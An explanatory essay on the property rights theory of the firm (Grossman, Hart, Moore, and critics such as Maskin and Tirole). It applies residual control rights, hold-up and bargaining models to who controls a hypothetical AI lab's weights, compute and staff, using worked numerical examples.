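# Residual control rights in AI labs: who decides over weights, compute and staff when contracts are silent

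## What does ownership mean when a contract is silent?

A residual control right is the right to decide what happens to an asset when contracts and the law leave the matter open. The term comes from the property rights theory of the firm, which the economists Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed in the 1980s to explain why a company would buy another instead of signing a contract with it. In their theory, owning an asset means holding the residual control rights over it. Their examples were printing presses, coal mines and car-body plants, but the question of who holds these rights also arises at frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most advanced AI models, because a lab depends on assets owned by several parties, under contracts that cannot cover everything that might happen.

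Suppose a lab rents its chips from a cloud company and has licensed its models to a business partner. The lab then finds that its newest model can do the work of its own researchers. It now wants to use every rented chip for research done by copies of the model. The partner wants to use the model for its own research in the same way. The cloud company sees that its chips have become more valuable and wants either more money or the chips back. Their contracts cover price, service levels and products, but not a model that does research, so someone has to decide how the chips and the model will be used.

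### Why contracts have gaps

A complete contract would specify what every party must do in every possible situation. If people could write such contracts for free, it would hardly matter who owned the chips. Hart (1995) points out in *Incomplete Contracts* that a rental agreement could then do everything a purchase does, because it would settle who may use the machine, when, for what, and what happens if it breaks.

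Real contracts are incomplete, and Tirole (1999), in *Incomplete Contracts*, sorts the usual explanations into unforeseen events, the cost of writing and the cost of enforcing. The invented lab could run into any of these. Its lawyers may never have thought of a model that does research. If they did, they had to define it in detail, including whether it counts if the model does half the work, needs a person to check it, or costs more than the person it replaces. Even with a good definition, a judge would have to establish that the model had met it, mostly on evidence that the lab holds. Economists call a fact verifiable if a party can prove it to a court or an arbitrator. Both sides may know that something has happened and still be unable to base an enforceable contract on it, because neither can prove it.

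Tirole is skeptical about the unforeseen events. Economists who model incomplete contracts assume that people choose their contracts and investments rationally, which requires some idea of what they stand to gain or lose, even if they don't know how it will come about. He distinguishes events that nobody foresees from events that nobody can describe in advance. A company that pays for research cannot specify the invention beforehand, but it knows that there may be one and what it might be worth. AI contracts are probably similar, since the people who sign them have heard of automated AI research but cannot describe it precisely enough for a clause. *An Economist's Perspective on the Theory of the Firm* (Hart 1989) had already argued that it may cost too much to contract for each of many unlikely events, even when the parties know quite well how much they will lose, on average, by leaving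 them out. A lab, for example, can expect trouble with its suppliers without knowing what the trouble will be about.

Some vagueness is deliberate. Coase (1937) observed in *The Nature of the Firm* that the longer a supply contract runs, the less the buyer will want to specify what the supplier must do, because the buyer does not yet know what he will need. The economist Peter Klein (2013) notes in *Hart on Incomplete Contracts* that Grossman, Hart and Moore had no explicit theory of why contracts are incomplete. Their critics considered this a serious weakness.

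### From Coase to hold-up

Coase asked why firms exist if prices coordinate the economy as well as economists believed. A workman who moves from one department to another goes because somebody tells him to, not because prices have changed. Coase answered that using the market has costs, because people have to find out what the prices are and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. Inside a firm, one contract replaces the series. It states only the limits within which the worker agrees to take directions, and the employer fills in the rest later.

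Coase's account already included a gap in the contract and someone with the authority to fill it, but where that authority comes from is less clear. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz objected in 1972, in an argument that Hart retells, that an employer has no more power over an employee than a shopper has over her grocer. If the employee refuses an order, the employer can end the relationship, just as the shopper can stop buying from the grocer.

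In the 1970s Oliver Williamson shifted attention to what happens after people commit. A specific investment is money or effort that is worth more inside one relationship than outside it, such as the money spent building a power station beside the mine that will supply it. The station's owner can choose among many mines before building but has only one afterwards.

Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, give a numerical example of this danger. A printer installs a press for a publisher, who agrees to pay $5,500 a day. Running the press costs $1,500 a day and the investment in it another $4,000, so the printer just breaks even. The next-best customer at that site would pay $3,500 a day, and moving the press elsewhere would bring in the equivalent of only $1,000. Once the press is installed, the publisher can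 claim hard times and push the price down to a little over $3,500. The printer does best to accept, losing nearly $2,000 a day to the publisher because only the printer had already invested.

This is hold-up, which means using another party's dependence to demand better terms after that party has invested. The press owner can also do it to a newspaper, which cannot skip a day, by reporting mysterious breakdowns and asking for more money. Klein and colleagues suggest this as a reason why newspaper publishers generally own their presses and book publishers generally do not, since a book can wait and presses all over the country can print it. Besides affecting who gets the $2,000, the risk of hold-up leads people to pay for standby equipment they would not otherwise need, or to avoid the specific investment altogether. A lab that writes its training software around one supplier's chips is making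 this kind of investment and has the same reason to hesitate.

Klein and colleagues expected the parties to escape the problem by putting both assets under one owner. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, complained that nobody had explained why this would help. The purchase turns a self-interested owner into a self-interested employee, and it is not obvious why he should behave any better. And if common ownership always reduced the problem, a company could buy its supplier, keep the old price as an internal price, pay the old owner the subsidiary's profit, and never be worse off, so nothing would limit the size of firms.

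### The right to decide about the missing things

In *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, the published version of his Nobel lecture, Hart (2017) recalls spending ten days with Grossman at the University of Chicago in the summer of 1983, working on the difference between a firm and a contract. Like Coase, they began with authority, but they got stuck because an ordinary supply contract can also give one side authority. For example, it may let the buyer choose the quantity at prices agreed in advance. Then they noticed that they had been assuming that contracts covered everything. Once they allowed for gaps, the question became "who has the right to decide about the missing things?" They concluded that the owner of the asset has that right.

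The 1986 paper defines ownership as the purchase of residual rights. Contractual rights are either specific, meaning the contract lists them, or residual, meaning it doesn't. Grossman and Hart illustrate this with another printer and publisher, whose contract covers a certain number of copies of a book. If news makes a second print run profitable and the contract has no clause on second runs, whoever owns the press decides whether to print one.

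Someone who rents a machine may find that it needs altering for a new job. Hart reasons that if the rental agreement does not cover alterations, the owner decides how and when to make them. The renter has only the rights that the agreement lists. Someone who expects to need many alterations would do better to buy the machine.

Hart's lecture also describes a hold-up in which nobody breaks a promise, unlike the printing-press story of 1978, in which the publisher went back on a deal. A power plant has a long contract with the coal mine next door that sets quantity, quality and price. Ten years in, ash content becomes important. High-ash coal is cheaper to dig but more expensive to burn, and the contract doesn't limit ash, so the mine's owner may be within her rights to deliver it and can charge the plant heavily to switch to low-ash coal. The lab, its partner and the cloud company can likewise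 keep to the letter of their contracts and still be at odds.

The right to decide strengthens the owner's bargaining position, but it does not get him whatever he likes. Grossman and Hart assume that once the new situation is clear, the parties bargain and agree on whatever creates the most value, no matter who owns what. The second print run therefore goes ahead, but the printer who owns the press gets more of the gain because he can decline to print if the talks fail. Ownership affects the bargain through each party's outside option, which is what that party can get without an agreement, given the assets it controls. According to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2016), a contract that cannot specify what the parties should do has to specify who decides when they disagree. In the formal model, which party should have that right depends on whose investment the relationship most needs.

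Ownership also has limits. A company that has pledged a machine as collateral may need its lender's permission to sell it, and Grossman and Hart exclude rights that the owner has given away or that a government has taken by force. In Hart's 1989 version, prior contracts, custom and law all limit the owner. When a contract doesn't cover a decision, the owner makes it only if the law also leaves it open.

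### Income, possession and licences

Residual income is what remains of an asset's earnings after all agreed payments. People often call whoever receives it the owner, but that person may have no control over the asset. Coase had already rejected the view, which he attributed to Frank Knight, that a firm is defined by a person who guarantees others a fixed income and keeps what is left. Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, separate the right to residual income from the right to control. A company that wants a share of another's profits can get it by contract, at least for profits that a court can verify. It needs to buy the other company's assets only if it wants to control them. By the same logic, an investor could have a claim to most of a lab's profits and no say over what the lab does with its models.

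Physical possession is harder to set aside. Foss and Foss (2014), in *Coasian and modern property rights economics*, contrast Hart's school with an older one, derived from Coase's work, that focused on effective control. Some members of the older school held that a thief has property rights in what he stole for as long as he can keep it. Hart's school starts from legal title and assumes that it is clear and perfectly enforced, which Foss and Foss think leaves out much of what happens in practice. The assumption does little harm with a coal mine, which can't be moved. In AI, however, title and possession are routinely in different hands. A lab that rents computing power stores its models on a cloud company's machines, which the company's technicians can switch off whether or not they have the right to.

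A licence normally gives someone specific rights over an asset and leaves the rest with the owner, just as a firm in Grossman and Hart's account can give another firm specific authority over its machines and still own them. But calling a contract a licence does not determine who controls a use that nobody foresaw. The licensor does if the contract lists the permitted uses, and the licensee does if it permits every use except those listed. Grossman and Hart also give little weight to labels. In their view, an insurance company that works through independent agents is as integrated as one with employees, provided that it owns the client list and the other important assets.

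### Weights, compute and staff

A frontier lab needs weights, compute and staff. Weights are the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model. Compute is the chips, data centers and power used to train and run models. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights and enough compute can run it. Staff are the researchers and engineers.

Anyone with access to weights can copy them without removing the original. Only one party can use a chip at a time. People cannot be property.

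These differences matter because Hart and Moore reduce ownership to the power to exclude others from an asset. The owner of a data center can lock people out, but the owner of weights needs a court once somebody else has a copy. Nobody can own staff. Hart counts machines, client lists, patents and copyrights among a firm's assets but leaves out human skill, because nobody can buy or sell it. Coase remarks in a footnote that a contract with no limits on the employer's powers would be voluntary slavery, and void. An employer's control over staff is instead indirect. Hart and Moore argue that workers who need an asset to be productive will act partly in the interest of whoever can exclude them from it, and an AI researcher cannot do much research without compute or weights.

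The invented lab may be at the start of a takeoff, a period in which AI speeds up AI research so much that capabilities rise far faster than before. Situations that earlier contracts don't cover would then come up one after another. Grossman and Hart assume the parties can wait until the facts are clear and renegotiate at no cost, but in a takeoff the facts might change again before anyone had signed. The lab would also increasingly use weights and compute, which have owners, for research it used to get from people, whom nobody can own.

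## How does the theory predict who should own which asset?

Grossman and Hart assume that people bargain efficiently, so ownership can affect efficiency only through what people do before they bargain. People have to invest before they know the terms of the deal, and they invest less when they expect somebody else to take part of the return. According to the theory, assets should belong to the owners under whom this underinvestment causes the smallest loss.

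### From ownership to investment

The model has two dates. At the first, the lab and the cloud company agree who will own the weights and who will own the compute, and one may pay the other for an asset. Each then invests on its own. The lab's researchers might learn how to get the most out of this company's chips, while the company's engineers learn how to keep this lab's training runs from crashing. By the second date, it is clear how the assets could best be used, so the two can now write a contract about their use, and they bargain over it. If the talks fail, each owner does what it likes with its own assets. Both sides know what they would lose without a deal, so they agree, and each gets its outside option plus half of whatever the agreement adds.

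Hold-up distorts only investments that a contract cannot specify. Hart points out that if a power plant's only investment were its decision to build beside a coal mine, the mine could pay the plant in advance for building there, and the payment would make up for any later hold-up. It is harder to write a contract about whether the plant installs a boiler that burns that mine's coal efficiently. A similar distinction probably applies to AI labs and their suppliers. Hold-up need not distort how much a cloud company spends on a data center, because a contract can set the sum, but it could distort how much ingenuity the company's engineers apply, which is hard to specify in a contract.

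Grossman and Hart also assume that the parties cannot contract on the benefits. They admit this assumption is very strong, since a court can check profits, which reflect some of a firm's performance. Hart and Moore argue that profit-sharing would be of limited use anyway, because someone who can threaten not to trade at the second date can force a renegotiation of how the gains are divided, whatever the earlier agreement said.

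The incentive to invest follows from the way the parties split the gains. Let V be what the lab and the cloud company can earn together, u what the lab can earn without the company, and w what the company can earn without the lab. An agreement adds V − u − w, so the lab receives

u + ½(V − u − w) = ½(V + u − w).

Now suppose the lab invests one more unit. V rises, and u rises too if the lab can use what it has learned elsewhere. But w stays the same, because Hart and Moore take investments to be in people's skills, which the cloud company cannot use without the people. The lab therefore earns, on that extra unit,

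marginal private return = ½ × (marginal value inside the partnership + marginal value outside it).

The lab keeps investing until its return on another unit no longer covers the cost. The two parties together would do best if the lab counted the whole marginal value inside the partnership. If a unit is worth 10 inside and 6 outside, the lab counts only 8, the average of the two, and stops too early. If the unit is worth nothing outside, the lab counts 5.

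Owning an asset raises the marginal value of a party's investment outside the relationship, because skills are worth more to someone who still has the asset to use them on. Ownership therefore affects investment even though the parties never actually separate. Grossman and Hart remark that it is odd for each manager to give half the weight in his decision to an outcome that never occurs.

Hart and Moore prove that underinvestment occurs under every form of ownership, with any number of parties, if an investment is worth most when all the people and assets are together. Grossman and Hart do not assume this, so in their model a party that controls everything may invest too much because it spends money on a fallback it will never use. Hart and Moore accept that the usual advice could then reverse, since hold-up would discourage wasteful spending.

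### A lab and a cloud company

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the lab invests x and the cloud company invests y, and together they can earn 10x + 6y. Investing costs the lab x²/2 and the company y²/2, so one more unit costs as much as the number of units already invested. Each party therefore invests an amount equal to what it would itself earn from one more unit.

If the lab leaves the partnership with no asset, its investment is worth nothing. Another unit of investment is worth 6 to the lab if it leaves with the weights, and 8 if it leaves with both the weights and the compute. For the cloud company, another unit of its own investment is worth 0 if it leaves with no asset, 4 with the compute and 5 with both.

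If the lab owns the weights and the company owns the compute, the lab invests ½ × (10 + 6) = 8 and the company invests ½ × (6 + 4) = 5. Together they earn 80 + 30 = 110, and their investments cost 32 + 12.5 = 44.5, which leaves a surplus of 65.5.

| Who owns what | Lab invests | Cloud company invests | Joint earnings | Surplus after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal investment, whoever owns | 10 | 6 | 136 | 68 |
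| Lab owns weights, company owns compute | 8 | 5 | 110 | 65.5 |
| Lab owns both | 9 | 3 | 108 | 63 |
| Cloud company owns both | 5 | 5.5 | 83 | about 55.4 |

When the lab buys the compute, it invests 9 instead of 8, but the company cuts its investment from 5 to 3. Investing slightly less than the ideal amount loses little value, because the last few units are barely worth their cost, but a large shortfall loses a great deal. Separate ownership is better in this example because it keeps both parties fairly close to the ideal.

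The theory also predicts that the parties will choose separate ownership. After its investment costs, the lab makes 37 under separate ownership and 49.5 if it owns both assets, so it would pay up to 12.5 for the compute. The cloud company's profit would drop from 28.5 to 13.5, so it would want at least 15, and the two don't trade. If the cloud company started out owning both assets, the lab could buy the weights at a price that suited both parties. This only works if the buyer has the money. Hart and Moore leave out limits on wealth, which matter to a lab that depends on its investors' money.

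The result changes if the company's investment becomes less important. If each unit adds 2 to joint earnings instead of 6, and is worth 1 outside the relationship to a company that owns the compute, separate ownership gives a surplus of about 49.9. The surplus is 51 if the lab owns both assets, because discouraging the company's investment now loses little.

Ownership by one party therefore has a drawback as well as a benefit. Hart illustrates the drawback with the manager of a coal mine who has an idea for running it better. If she owns the mine, she can carry out the idea and keep the gain. Once the power plant has bought the mine, she needs permission from her new boss, who can ask for part of the gain in return, so she has less reason to think of ideas. In its scientific background on the Nobel Prize (2018) website, the prize committee quotes Bengt Holmström, who shared the 2016 prize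 with Hart, on the same point. He sees owners' power to refuse to trade and go elsewhere as a virtue of markets, because this power motivates them. In the example, the cloud company invests 5 rather than 3 because it can hold up the lab.

So far each asset has been of some use alone. Suppose instead that the lab's weights and the cloud company's chips are worthless without each other. Under separate ownership, neither party can then earn anything without the other's agreement. The lab invests 5, the company invests 3, and the surplus is only 51. The surplus is still 63 if the lab owns both assets, and even if the cloud company owns both it is 55.4, so one of them should own both assets.

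How far this applies to a real lab depends on the market for compute. Weights are useless without chips, but they may run well enough on another company's chips. If a lab can move its models within a week, its situation is close to the original example. If it has built its software around a single supplier and no other supplier has chips to spare, its situation is close to the case in which neither asset is useful without the other.

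Grossman and Hart applied their own model to insurance, where the asset is the client list. An agent has to work to find clients who will stay, and the insurer pays him a commission each time they renew. If the insurer owns the list, it can raise prices or let its service get worse, and the agent loses his commissions when the clients leave. An agent who owns the list can take them to another insurer. But then the insurer has less reason to spend money training him or advertising for clients, because he can take those clients too.

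The theory predicts that insurance agents will own their client lists where renewals depend heavily on the agent's work. In figures from the 1970s and 1980s, agents who owned their lists brought in about 65 percent of premiums for property and casualty insurance, which clients renew often, and about 12 percent for life insurance. The pattern held within life insurance too. About 46 percent of agents frequently placed term policies, which must be renewed every few years, with companies that let agents keep the list, compared with 19 percent for whole-life policies. These figures fit the theory but don't rule out other explanations, and the economist Howard Marvel had explained some of the same patterns by insurers' need to protect their advertising.

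### Dividing the gains among three or more

With three parties there is no obvious equivalent of splitting the gain in half, so Hart and Moore use the Shapley value, which measures how much a party contributes to every group it might join. In the calculation, the parties enter an imaginary room one at a time, and each receives the amount by which its arrival increases what the people in the room can earn with the assets they control. A party's Shapley value is the average of what it receives over all possible orders of entry.

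Write v(1) for what party 1 can earn alone, v(12) for what parties 1 and 2 can earn together, and so on, each time with the assets that the group controls. Then

party 1's share = ⅓ v(1) + ⅙ [v(12) − v(2)] + ⅙ [v(13) − v(3)] + ⅓ [v(123) − v(23)].

Three parties can enter in six orders. Party 1 comes first in two orders and last in two, so each of those positions has a weight of one third. It comes second just after party 2 in one order and just after party 3 in another. With only two parties, the same method gives each its outside option plus half the gain.

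Hart and Moore illustrate this with a luxury yacht. A chef can learn a new cuisine at a cost of 100. The resulting cruise is worth 240 to a tycoon and nothing to anybody else. The yacht also needs a skipper, but any skipper will do.

If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs both the skipper and the tycoon to produce the 240. Every term in the formula is then zero except v(123), so the chef gets a third of 240, which is 80, and doesn't learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, he and the chef can produce the 240 with another skipper. The chef then gets ⅙ × 240 + ⅓ × 240 = 120, and learns the cuisine.

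The chef would also learn it if he owned the yacht himself. But suppose the skipper can also add 240 to the value of the cruise by studying the history of the local islands, which would again cost 100. If the chef owns the yacht, the skipper has to bargain with both the chef and the tycoon. He expects to get 80, which is less than his cost, so he doesn't study. The chef and the skipper both invest only if the tycoon owns the yacht, even though the tycoon himself invests nothing.

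### Who should control what

The yacht example shows why a party who is indispensable to an asset should own it. Hart and Moore call a party indispensable if, without him, the asset adds nothing to the return on anyone else's investment. The others already need his agreement, so they lose nothing if he also owns the asset. If someone else owned it, they would need that owner's agreement as well as his.

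Who should own an asset also depends on whose investment matters. Hart and Moore show that if only one party's investment matters, that party should own all the assets, because this gives it the strongest possible fallback and nobody else's incentives need protecting. When several parties' investments matter, giving an asset to one party weakens another's incentive to invest, as with the lab and the cloud company.

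Indispensable people also limit what a buyer can gain from an asset. Hart notes that buying the coal mine would do the power plant little good if only the mine's current manager could run it. She would no longer own the mine, but she could still demand a huge raise before digging the right kind of coal.

Hart and Moore call assets strictly complementary if they add nothing unless people use them together, like a lock and its key or the two ends of a pipeline. Such assets should have the same owner. Suppose the chef owned the yacht's galley and the skipper owned its hull. Neither part would be useful without the other, so the tycoon would have to bargain with both owners. If the chef also gets the hull, he no longer needs the skipper's consent and the tycoon has one fewer person to deal with. The skipper loses no bargaining power, since a hull without a galley was useless to him. This argument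 does not settle which of them should own the whole yacht. In *Two Remarks on the Property-Rights Literature*, Maskin and Tirole (1999) examine how well such predictions hold up when the parties can use options or financial markets to reveal what an asset is worth to them.

Under the theory, independent assets should have separate owners. If two businesses gain nothing from each other, a common owner adds someone who can demand a share of the return on other people's work while contributing nothing in exchange, so people work less. Hart and Moore use these results together to explain why firms stop growing. A firm gains from bringing complementary assets under one owner but loses once it starts to absorb largely unrelated ones.

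Most assets fall somewhere in between, and a merger can also affect a third party that owns neither of the merging firms. Suppose a lab buys computing power from two cloud companies, and, to use invented numbers again, an extra unit of the lab's investment is worth 10 with chips and nothing without them. If either company can supply all the chips the lab needs, the lab can expect to keep about 6.7 of the 10, because it gets the full return in every order in which at least one of the companies enters the room before it. After the two merge, it can expect only 5. But if the lab needs both companies' chips at the same time, it can expect about 3.3 before the merger and 5 afterwards. Hart and Moore reach the same general conclusion, that a merger of competing suppliers discourages their customer from investing, while a merger of suppliers whose products the customer needs together can encourage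 it.

The theory makes a strong assumption that bargaining is efficient. Hart and Moore offer only a rough argument about what happens without it. If every new agreement had a small chance of falling through, even when it would benefit everybody, the parties would want to need as few agreements as possible. They would still put complementary assets under one owner and give control to the people nobody can do without. This is some reassurance that these predictions hold in a fast-changing industry, where deals may well fall through.

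### Joint ownership and vetoes

In Hart and Moore's model, it is wasteful to share an asset and give each party a veto, though two parties who cannot agree on an owner may be tempted to do so. If the lab and the cloud company both have a veto over the weights and the compute, neither can use either when talks fail, so neither has a fallback. The lab then invests 5, the company invests 3, and the surplus is 51, which is lower than under any arrangement in the table.

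Voting can work better than vetoes when there are many owners. Hart and Moore consider an asset that is useful only when more than half of a group of skilled people are present. The group should then control it by majority vote. Any coalition that can make good use of the asset contains a majority and so controls it, while the people outside that coalition could do nothing with the asset on their own. Hart and Moore use this to explain partnerships.

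Hart and Moore also apply voting to an oil pipeline that serves many refineries. If the refineries' investments matter much more than the pipeline operator's, the refineries should share control of the pipeline, with more votes for those whose investments matter more. In practice, refineries do own pipelines jointly, in shares that depend on how much they use them. This reasoning doesn't carry over directly to a large data center, because Hart and Moore assume that the pipeline has room for everybody, while labs that share a data center compete for the same chips.

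Giving an outsider a casting vote is another way to avoid deadlock. Suppose two parties both need an asset but don't need each other. If one owns it, he keeps the whole marginal return on his investment and the other keeps half of his. If the two share control with an outsider by majority vote, each keeps two-thirds. That is more balanced, but the outsider receives a share without contributing anything. Hart and Moore find that tossing a coin for ownership at the second date would be better still, since each party could then expect to keep three-quarters.

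The case against vetoes assumes that people invest in their own skills. Hart and Moore mention an exception, in which two people build a machine together to sell. If only one owns it, the other has no reason to work on it, so joint ownership, which gives each a veto, may be better. Work on an AI model is often like this, because much of what researchers achieve ends up in the weights, which remain useful to whoever holds them after the researchers leave.

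This changes the incentive formula. If the lab's investment also improves what the other party could earn alone, the lab strengthens its opponent in the bargaining:

marginal private return = ½ × (marginal value inside + own marginal value outside − the other party's marginal gain outside).

In the earlier case where the cloud company owns both assets, suppose each unit of the lab's work also raises what the company could earn without the lab by 4. The lab then invests ½ × (10 + 0 − 4) = 3 instead of 5, and the surplus falls from about 55.4 to 43.4. Mutual vetoes would give a higher surplus, 51. Separate ownership still gives 65.5 if the lab keeps its weights from the company. The original formula omits this reason for a lab to invest less when its partner will end up with the model.

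Schmitz (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts, Shared Ownership, and Investment Incentives*, finds that even here the parties can do without vetoes. In his model they can divide the asset into shares, and if talks fail, each receives that percentage of the asset's value. Suppose two equal partners improve the same machine. Each unit of work adds 10 to its value for whoever has it, and costs follow the same rule as before. If one partner owns the machine, the other does nothing, because his work would raise what the owner gets if talks fail by as much as it raises their joint earnings, leaving him no gain. The surplus is then 50. With either mutual vetoes or half shares, each partner invests 5 and the surplus is 75. In Schmitz's model, a veto never provides better incentives than a suitable division into shares, whether people invest in their skills or in the machine.

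Schmitz also finds that when both partners invest in the machine itself and have the same costs, the partner who values it less may be the better initial owner. The other partner gets the machine after bargaining. Until then, the owner's fallback rises less with the other partner's work, so the other partner has more to gain from working. *Partnerships based on Joint Ownership* (Blonski and Herbold, 2024) looks for the conditions under which joint ownership gives partners the best incentives to cooperate, in a model where renegotiation has costs.

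### Why workers look to the asset's owner

Grossman and Hart considered only the managers at the top. Hart and Moore added employees, who own no assets but also invest, for instance by learning skills that are useful only with a particular machine. A worker who does this will later have to bargain with whoever can deny him access to the machine, so he learns skills that person will value.

A firm's owner has more influence over a worker than a customer does, because the owner can dismiss that worker and keep the machines and everybody else. A customer who is unhappy with the worker can only stop dealing with the whole firm. The worker's future depends on the owner, so he pays more attention to the owner's wishes.

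When firm A buys firm B, the effect on employees depends on which firm they work for. An employee of A gains because his boss now brings both firms' assets to any deal, which makes the employee's skills more valuable. An employee of B also has a boss with more assets, but he may still need his old boss, who no longer controls any assets. If so, he has to bargain with two people instead of one and has less reason to invest. This disadvantage disappears if the old boss is easy to replace. When another company buys a lab, the effect on the lab's researchers would therefore depend largely on whether the people who led their work were replaceable.

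Hart and Moore show that giving staff ownership of the assets does little to strengthen their incentives to invest when there are many of them. Suppose that everybody needs the asset but each individual is replaceable. A worker who does not own it keeps half of the marginal return on his investment, and a sole owner keeps all of it. Dividing control among n workers can raise the average share to at most ½ + 1/(2n). For a hundred workers that is 50.5 percent, barely more than the half a non-owner keeps. If one person's investment matters as much as everybody else's combined, that person should have control. This argument does not cover workers who are hard to replace as a group, for whom majority voting may be better.

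Ownership can also influence what people learn. In another of Hart and Moore's examples, a worker can choose among skills at no cost and will later deal with two people, one of whom is indispensable. If the indispensable person owns the asset, the worker leans toward skills that would be useful to the two of them alone. If the other person owns it, the worker can earn nothing without both of them and picks the skill that is best for all three. The rule that indispensable people should own assets therefore concerns how much people invest, and it can fail when the important question is what they invest in.

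### Whose surplus counts

In the theory, the best ownership structure is the one that maximises the parties' joint surplus. Grossman and Hart add up the net benefits of the two managers, and Hart and Moore add up what all the parties can earn and subtract what they invest. Neither sum includes people outside the deal, so harm to them does not affect which structure is best under the theory.

Hart and Moore conclude that outside parties should have no control rights. They use "outside party" to mean someone whose participation adds nothing to what the others can earn. Someone who might be harmed by an AI model would fit that description, because avoiding the harm does not count as earnings. The conclusion therefore does not show that the public, or a regulator acting for it, should have no control rights.

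Including such harm can reverse the ranking. Suppose that in the earlier example, each unit the lab invests does 5 worth of damage to outsiders. After subtracting the damage, the surplus is 25.5 under separate ownership, 18 if the lab owns both assets and about 30.4 if the cloud company does. Mutual vetoes give 26, slightly more than separate ownership. The arrangements that most discourage the lab from investing now do better, because the lab should invest only 5 units.

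For an investment that benefits outsiders, such as research into making models safer, the ideal in the table would instead be too low, and hold-up would reduce the investment further.

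## Has the theory survived its critics and its tests?

The theory's predictions about who should own what depend on the premise that people cannot reward each other's investments by contract. Maskin and Tirole (1999) challenged that premise in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*. They argued that people who can foresee their possible earnings, as the theory assumes, can write a contract about those earnings and fill in the physical details later. For example, a lab and a cloud company could agree on how to divide the value of whatever turned out to be the best use of their assets, and describe that use, such as building a model that does research, once they knew it.

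In their simplest example, a buyer wants one good out of many but cannot yet tell which. The right one will be worth a known sum to him and the others nothing. Under the contract, the seller names a good when the time comes, and the buyer either takes it at that sum or pays nothing. The seller gains by naming the right one, so neither side needs to own the other's assets. Such a contract is harder to write when both sides will learn the good's value but cannot prove it to a court.

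### A game that rewards the truth

Economists solve this problem by writing a game into the contract. *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2012) explains it with a good worth either 14 or 10 to its buyer. For an AI lab, the good could be a licence to its new model and the buyer its business partner. The partner has to state what the licence is worth and pay that amount.

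If the partner reports 14, it pays 14. If it reports 10, the lab can accept 10 or challenge the report. A challenged partner pays a fine of 9 to an outsider and may then buy the licence for 6. If it buys, the lab gets the 6 and the fine. If it refuses, the lab also pays a fine of 9, and a coin toss decides who gets the licence.

Suppose the licence is worth 14 and the partner reports 10. Once challenged, the partner would rather buy the licence, which gains it 8, than take a 50% chance of getting it, which is worth 7. The lab therefore collects 15 by challenging, instead of 10, and the partner loses 1, when it would have broken even by reporting honestly. If the licence is worth 10, buying gains the partner only 4 and the 50% chance is worth 5, so it refuses to buy. The lab would lose 4 by challenging, so it doesn't challenge an honest report.

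The partner tells the truth in both cases, so the lab receives the full value of the licence. The lab keeps the whole gain from any work that makes the higher value more likely, so it has no reason to hold back. Hart describes a similar game for the coal mine, in which the mine's manager earns exactly what she would have made by owning the mine. Maskin and Tirole's general result, which they call an irrelevance theorem, is that under certain conditions people lose nothing by being unable to describe the future.

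One of the theorem's conditions concerns facts that stop mattering to anyone. Maskin and Tirole imagine a widget that comes out blue if its maker worked hard and red if he didn't. Nobody cares about the color, so no later game can get people to reveal it. If the parties had foreseen the colors, they could have made the maker's pay depend on them. Maskin acknowledges in *On Indescribable Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* that indescribable events can matter when the theorem's conditions fail, but he and Tirole had found that virtually every model of incomplete contracts met those conditions.

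### Renegotiation, errors and fines

The game relies on fines paid to an outsider. When a fine falls due, the lab and the partner would both do better to cancel the contract and share the money, and if they expect to do that, the fine no longer deters lying. Hart and Moore's *Foundations of incomplete contracts* (1998, published 1999) answered Maskin and Tirole with a model meant to put incomplete contracts on a rigorous footing. Ilya Segal added complexity in a 1999 model where only one of many possible products turns out to be the right one. As the number of possible products grows, even the best contract achieves little more than having no contract.

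According to Hart's lecture, these replies require that the parties not mind risk, be unable to use outsiders, and always be able to renegotiate after the game is over. Hart admits he is not very comfortable with such strong assumptions.

Maskin and Tirole doubted that rational people would let renegotiation undermine their contract. The parties could register the contract publicly and agree that whoever produced evidence of a side deal would collect a large penalty from the other. Each would have a reason to inform on the other. Hart pointed out to them that the parties might get around this by trading through a middleman. If one party dislikes risk even slightly, no outsider is needed to receive the fine, because it can be a gamble between the two parties that is worth nothing to the one who receives it but is very unpleasant for the one who pays.

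Aghion and colleagues found a different weakness. Suppose the lab and the partner each have a nearly perfect estimate of what the licence is worth, and the partner's is more accurate. If the lab expects honesty, it will take a report of 10 as evidence that its own estimate of 14 was wrong, and it won't challenge. The partner can therefore report 10 when it believes the licence is worth 14, however small the errors in the estimates are. Aghion and colleagues prove that redesigning the game does not entirely remove the problem, because small errors can always create an additional stable outcome that is bad.

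They also find that ownership can give the lab a reason to improve the model when only the partner knows its value. Suppose the values are again 14 and 10, and the lab could earn 10 by using a low-value model itself. If the lab owns the model, it can ask for just under 14 and keep the model if the partner declines. Improving the model from 10 to 14 then earns the lab almost the whole difference. Without this fallback, the partner would always claim the lower value, so the lab would earn about the same whether or not it improved the model and would have no reason to do so.

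Early laboratory sessions mentioned by Aghion and colleagues suggest that such errors matter. Subjects played the game ten times. In the last five rounds, buyers lied about a high value 24 percent of the time when they knew it exactly, and 42 percent of the time when each side had only a signal that was right nine times out of ten. Even the 24 percent is a problem for the theory, which predicts zero. *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation* (Aghion, Fehr and colleagues, 2017) confirmed that the game fails in a substantial number of cases even when everybody knows the value.

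Later work has partly answered this objection. *Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (2016), a Bank of England working paper, argues that people usually know their own preferences best, and considers only errors consistent with that. In *Getting dynamic implementation to work* (2023), Chen, Holden and colleagues designed a new kind of two-stage game that withstands small errors. In their experiments, the game got people to tell the truth and to invest efficiently when each could hold up the other. People were also willing to use it when given the choice.

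Eighteen years after Maskin and Tirole's paper, Hart knew of no contract outside the laboratory that used such a game. He rejects the explanation that judges would not understand these games, because many judges are smart and would have learned by now. He concludes that people are not fully rational. Tirole's 1999 survey, *Incomplete Contracts*, is more optimistic about the rational approach and argues that a theory of complete contracts might still explain why ownership exists. *The Law and Economics of Incomplete Contracts*, a review from legal scholarship, objects that these games depend on perfect and costless enforcement, which no court system provides.

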